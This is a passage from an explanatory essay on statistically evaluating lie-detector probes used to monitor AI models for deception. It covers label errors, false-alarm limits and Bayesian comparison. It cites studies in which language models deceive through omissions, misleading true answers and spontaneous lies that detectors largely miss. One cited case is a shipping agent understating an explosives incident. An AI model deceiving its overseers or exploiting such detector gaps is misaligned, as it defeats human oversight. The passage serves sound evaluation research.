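Label errors can favour one classifier if it has learned the labeller's mistakes, although developers sometimes defend imperfect labels by saying the errors affect both classifiers equally. Suppose a language model labels the 400 transcripts and gets 20 wrong. A perfect detector would agree with 380 of the labels, while a probe that reproduced the labeller's output, errors included, would agree with all 400. The probe would be scored as correct on all 20 transcripts where the two disagree, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.000002 in favour of the worse detector.

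Rechecking the disagreements by hand would expose this mistake, because all 20 labels would be wrong. Rechecking is less useful when the labels consistently measure something other than the property in the claim. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers present some probes as deception detectors although they are effectively trained to detect lies. A model can deceive someone without lying, by giving a true but misleading answer.

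Labels can also change with the labeller's instructions. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether other models' answers were deceptive, and compared two versions of its instructions. Of 200 answers from a model whose training had pressured it to deceive, GPT-4o labelled 57.5% deceptive with the old instructions and 74.0% with the new ones. A person who couldn't see either label rechecked all 81 disagreements across three models, and agreed with the new label in 55 cases and the old one in 24. With the old instructions, GPT-4o often missed lies of omission.

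The recheck is good evidence that the new instructions are better, though it relied on one person and couldn't find errors that both versions made. It also suggests that label errors are not random. When the two versions disagreed, the old one matched the person's label 37% of the time on transcripts from the original model, but only 15% of the time on transcripts from the model trained under pressure. A comparison of classifiers could therefore change with the model that produced the transcripts, even if neither classifier changed.

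### The size of the lead

The same accuracy lead, with the same p-value, can have very different effects in use depending on whether it comes from deceptive or honest transcripts. Suppose a service handles a million honest conversations and 100 deceptive ones a day. If the probe's 12-case lead comes entirely from the 200 deceptive transcripts, its TPR is 6 points higher than the baseline's, and it will catch about 6 more deceptive conversations a day. If the lead comes entirely from the honest transcripts, its FPR is 6 points lower, and it will raise 60,000 fewer false alarms a day.

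A developer could argue that many studies aim to learn what a model represents, not to choose a monitor. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) takes this position, using AUROC to study how activations encode different types of lie. It accepts that a deployed detector would need strict limits on false positives and leaves those to future work. AUROC is reasonable for that question, but the paper's AUROCs can't support the claim that a detector is better for safety.

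In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a detector with a high AUROC caught most lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% required a false positive rate above 10%. The detector might suit an operator who wants occasional warnings, but not one who needs to catch nearly every lie.

### Zero false alarms

Suppose the probe raises no false alarms on the 200 honest transcripts. The best estimate of its FPR is zero, but a detector with a low FPR could also get through 200 transcripts without one. If the true rate is f and the transcripts are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n transcripts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of f that makes this chance 5%, which is

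1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 200 honest transcripts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is about 1.5%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts. On a service with a million honest conversations a day, a rate within that limit could produce up to 15,000 false alarms. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms.

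For k false alarms, the exact limit is the false-alarm rate at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. One false alarm in 200 gives a limit of about 2.35%. The limit for zero false alarms still holds if the developers set the threshold at the highest score among the honest transcripts, even though this guarantees that none of those transcripts exceeds it. It does not hold if they also used those transcripts to pick the probe from many candidates.

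The limit is much higher when cases come in groups. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested how often a method for finding faults in a simulated system reports a fault where there is none. They ran about 3.5 million simulated episodes but treated the system's 20 components as the sample. They found no false reports in any component, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. The invented evaluation also has 20 families. If the probe raises no false alarms in any of them, it could still raise at least one in up to 13.9% of similar families.

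### Test cases and cases in use

The lie-detector study by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows that a classifier can score well overall and still fail on the cases that matter most. They trained probes on two Llama models to separate deceptive answers from truthful ones. On the test data, the AUROC was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the deceptive answers came from prompts that instructed the model to deceive. A minority were spontaneous, meaning the model deceived without being told to, which is closer to what an operator fears.

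| | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Deceptive answers in the test set | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Spontaneous ones among them | 271 | 122 |
| Spontaneous ones flagged | 9% | 2% |

The overall AUROC could hardly have revealed the problem, because only 4% of the larger model's deceptive answers were spontaneous. A detector that ranked every instructed lie above every truthful answer, but ranked the spontaneous lies at random, would have an AUROC of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, the same as the real detector. A test on the pooled cases is therefore not a severe test of the claim that the detector catches spontaneous lies.

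Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each deceptive answer with the truthful answer to the same prompt, which controls for the possibility that spontaneous lies occur in unusual scenarios. The deceptive answer scored higher in 53–72% of the spontaneous pairs and 90–100% of the instructed pairs.

They don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In one example, an AI in charge of shipping admitted that explosives had passed through its checks, in almost the same words as the truthful answer. Some of the supposed lies may be mislabelled honest answers. But even if half of them were, and the detector had flagged none of those, its detection rates would only double, to 18% and 4%.

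*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also finds that probes trained on instructed deception do worse on spontaneous deception than probes trained on spontaneous deception. The probes trained on instructed cases did no better than chance at identifying the type of deception. The activation directions for the two kinds of deception still partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.44 for omissions and 0.52 for fabrications, compared with 0.01 by chance.

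A detector's false positive rate (FPR) can change as much as its detection rate when it is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds to catch 90% of lies. For models above one billion parameters, the detectors flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers when the training and test data came from the same dataset. When they trained detectors for the Qwen models on a different dataset, the detectors flagged more than 30%. An exact upper limit on the FPR does not account for such a change, because it applies only to cases like those in the test.

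Nobody can sample from future cases, but this premise doesn't have to hold perfectly. Developers can report results separately for each kind of case, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, and the operator can label a small random sample of real traffic. A limit of 1.5% from 200 honest conversations on the service itself is more informative about the service than a limit of 0.1% from a benchmark.

### Large p-values

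A large p-value doesn't show that two classifiers are equally accurate. In the high-disagreement version, the probe's p-value is about 0.2, but with 400 transcripts and that much disagreement, the test would miss a true three-point lead 71% of the time. The data are good evidence only that the probe's lead is below about 6.5 points, a claim with a severity of 0.95.

Even a p-value of 1 doesn't establish that two classifiers are equally accurate. If they disagree on 20 cases and each is right on 10, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is −2.2 to 2.2 points. If they disagree on 72 and each is right on 36, the interval is −4.2 to 4.2 points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 in both cases, but the second interval includes differences nearly twice as large.

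A test can easily miss a real advantage. Berrar gave one of two identical classifiers the correct answers to 2% of the cases, then compared them. Only 200 of 1,000 repeats were significant at 0.05, and the average test statistic corresponded to a p-value of 0.085.

Safety claims often rest on large p-values. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied a training method in which a lie detector flags suspicious answers for expensive reviewers. They report that a cheaper version, which penalises every flagged answer without review, caused no statistically significant increase in deception. They did at most a few training runs per setting, so they could easily have missed a moderate increase.

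They also give a better argument that the two versions should perform alike. The versions differ only in how they treat honest answers that the detector flags by mistake, and these were rare. With one detector, they made up only 10.3% of honest answers even when the threshold was low enough to catch every lie. But the cheaper version also did about as well when the false positive rate was roughly 50%, which this argument doesn't explain. An operator who wants to rely on the cheaper version should decide how large an increase in deception would be acceptable and test whether the actual increase is smaller than that.

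### Intervals, Bayesian comparison and tests

Benavoli and colleagues argue that researchers should abandon significance tests for comparing classifiers. Researchers want to know how probable it is that one classifier is better, and by how much. Bayesian methods estimate this directly by using the data to update a prior distribution for the difference in accuracy. Benavoli and colleagues treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, and calculate the probabilities that the true difference falls inside and outside that range.

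With a flat prior and a normal approximation, the low-disagreement data give a 96% probability that the probe leads by more than one point and a 4% probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent, meaning within one point of each other. The high-disagreement data give an 83% probability that the probe leads by more than one point, a 14% probability of practical equivalence, and a 3% probability that the probe is worse by more than one point. These probabilities are more useful to an operator than the corresponding p-values of 0.012 and 0.2.

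Benavoli and colleagues applied a significance test and a Bayesian analysis to 540 comparisons, from ten pairs of algorithms on 54 datasets. The significance test rejected equality in 199 of them. In those 199, the Bayesian analysis found a practical difference with at least 95% probability in 142, practical equivalence in 6, and no clear answer in 51. The significance test cannot establish equivalence, but the Bayesian analysis found the algorithms practically equivalent in 74 of the 341 comparisons where the test didn't reject equality.

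Much of this improvement comes from the one-point margin rather than from Bayesian reasoning. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that, with the prior they chose, the Bayesian probabilities are numerically equal to p-values from the corresponding *t* test. Conventional tests against a one-point margin would therefore have given nearly the same verdicts. In the invented example, the 96% and 83% probabilities of a lead above one point also equal the severities in the table.

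The approaches differ more when the analyst has prior information. Suppose most new probes are about as accurate as the baseline, and an analyst expresses this as a normal prior on the probe's lead, centred on zero with a standard deviation of two points. The probability that the probe leads by more than one point then falls from 96% to 91% with low disagreement, and from 83% to 61% with high disagreement. A prior based on a record of earlier probes guards against overreacting to noisy results, but a developer could also choose a prior that favours the new product.

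Bayesian probabilities also make it easier to account for how bad a wrong decision would be. If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as making no decision, deciding is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 95%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%. By that lower threshold, an operator who can easily switch back to the old monitor might reasonably try the probe even on the high-disagreement data.

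The main argument for keeping tests is that they control the rate of false rejections without needing a prior. A cut-off fixed in advance also makes it harder for developers to reinterpret a disappointing result. Berrar thinks abandoning tests is unrealistic because they are so widely used, and recommends reporting replication probabilities alongside p-values. Intervals and Bayesian probabilities still need the five premises, since wrong labels or unrepresentative cases distort them as much as they distort p-values.

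For choosing a monitor, an interval for its lead over the baseline at the intended threshold is more informative than a p-value against equality between the two. A prior is worth adding if there is a good record of similar probes. A test is better when any effect at all would answer the question and the null distribution is known exactly, as with the newspaper's hidden random number described earlier.
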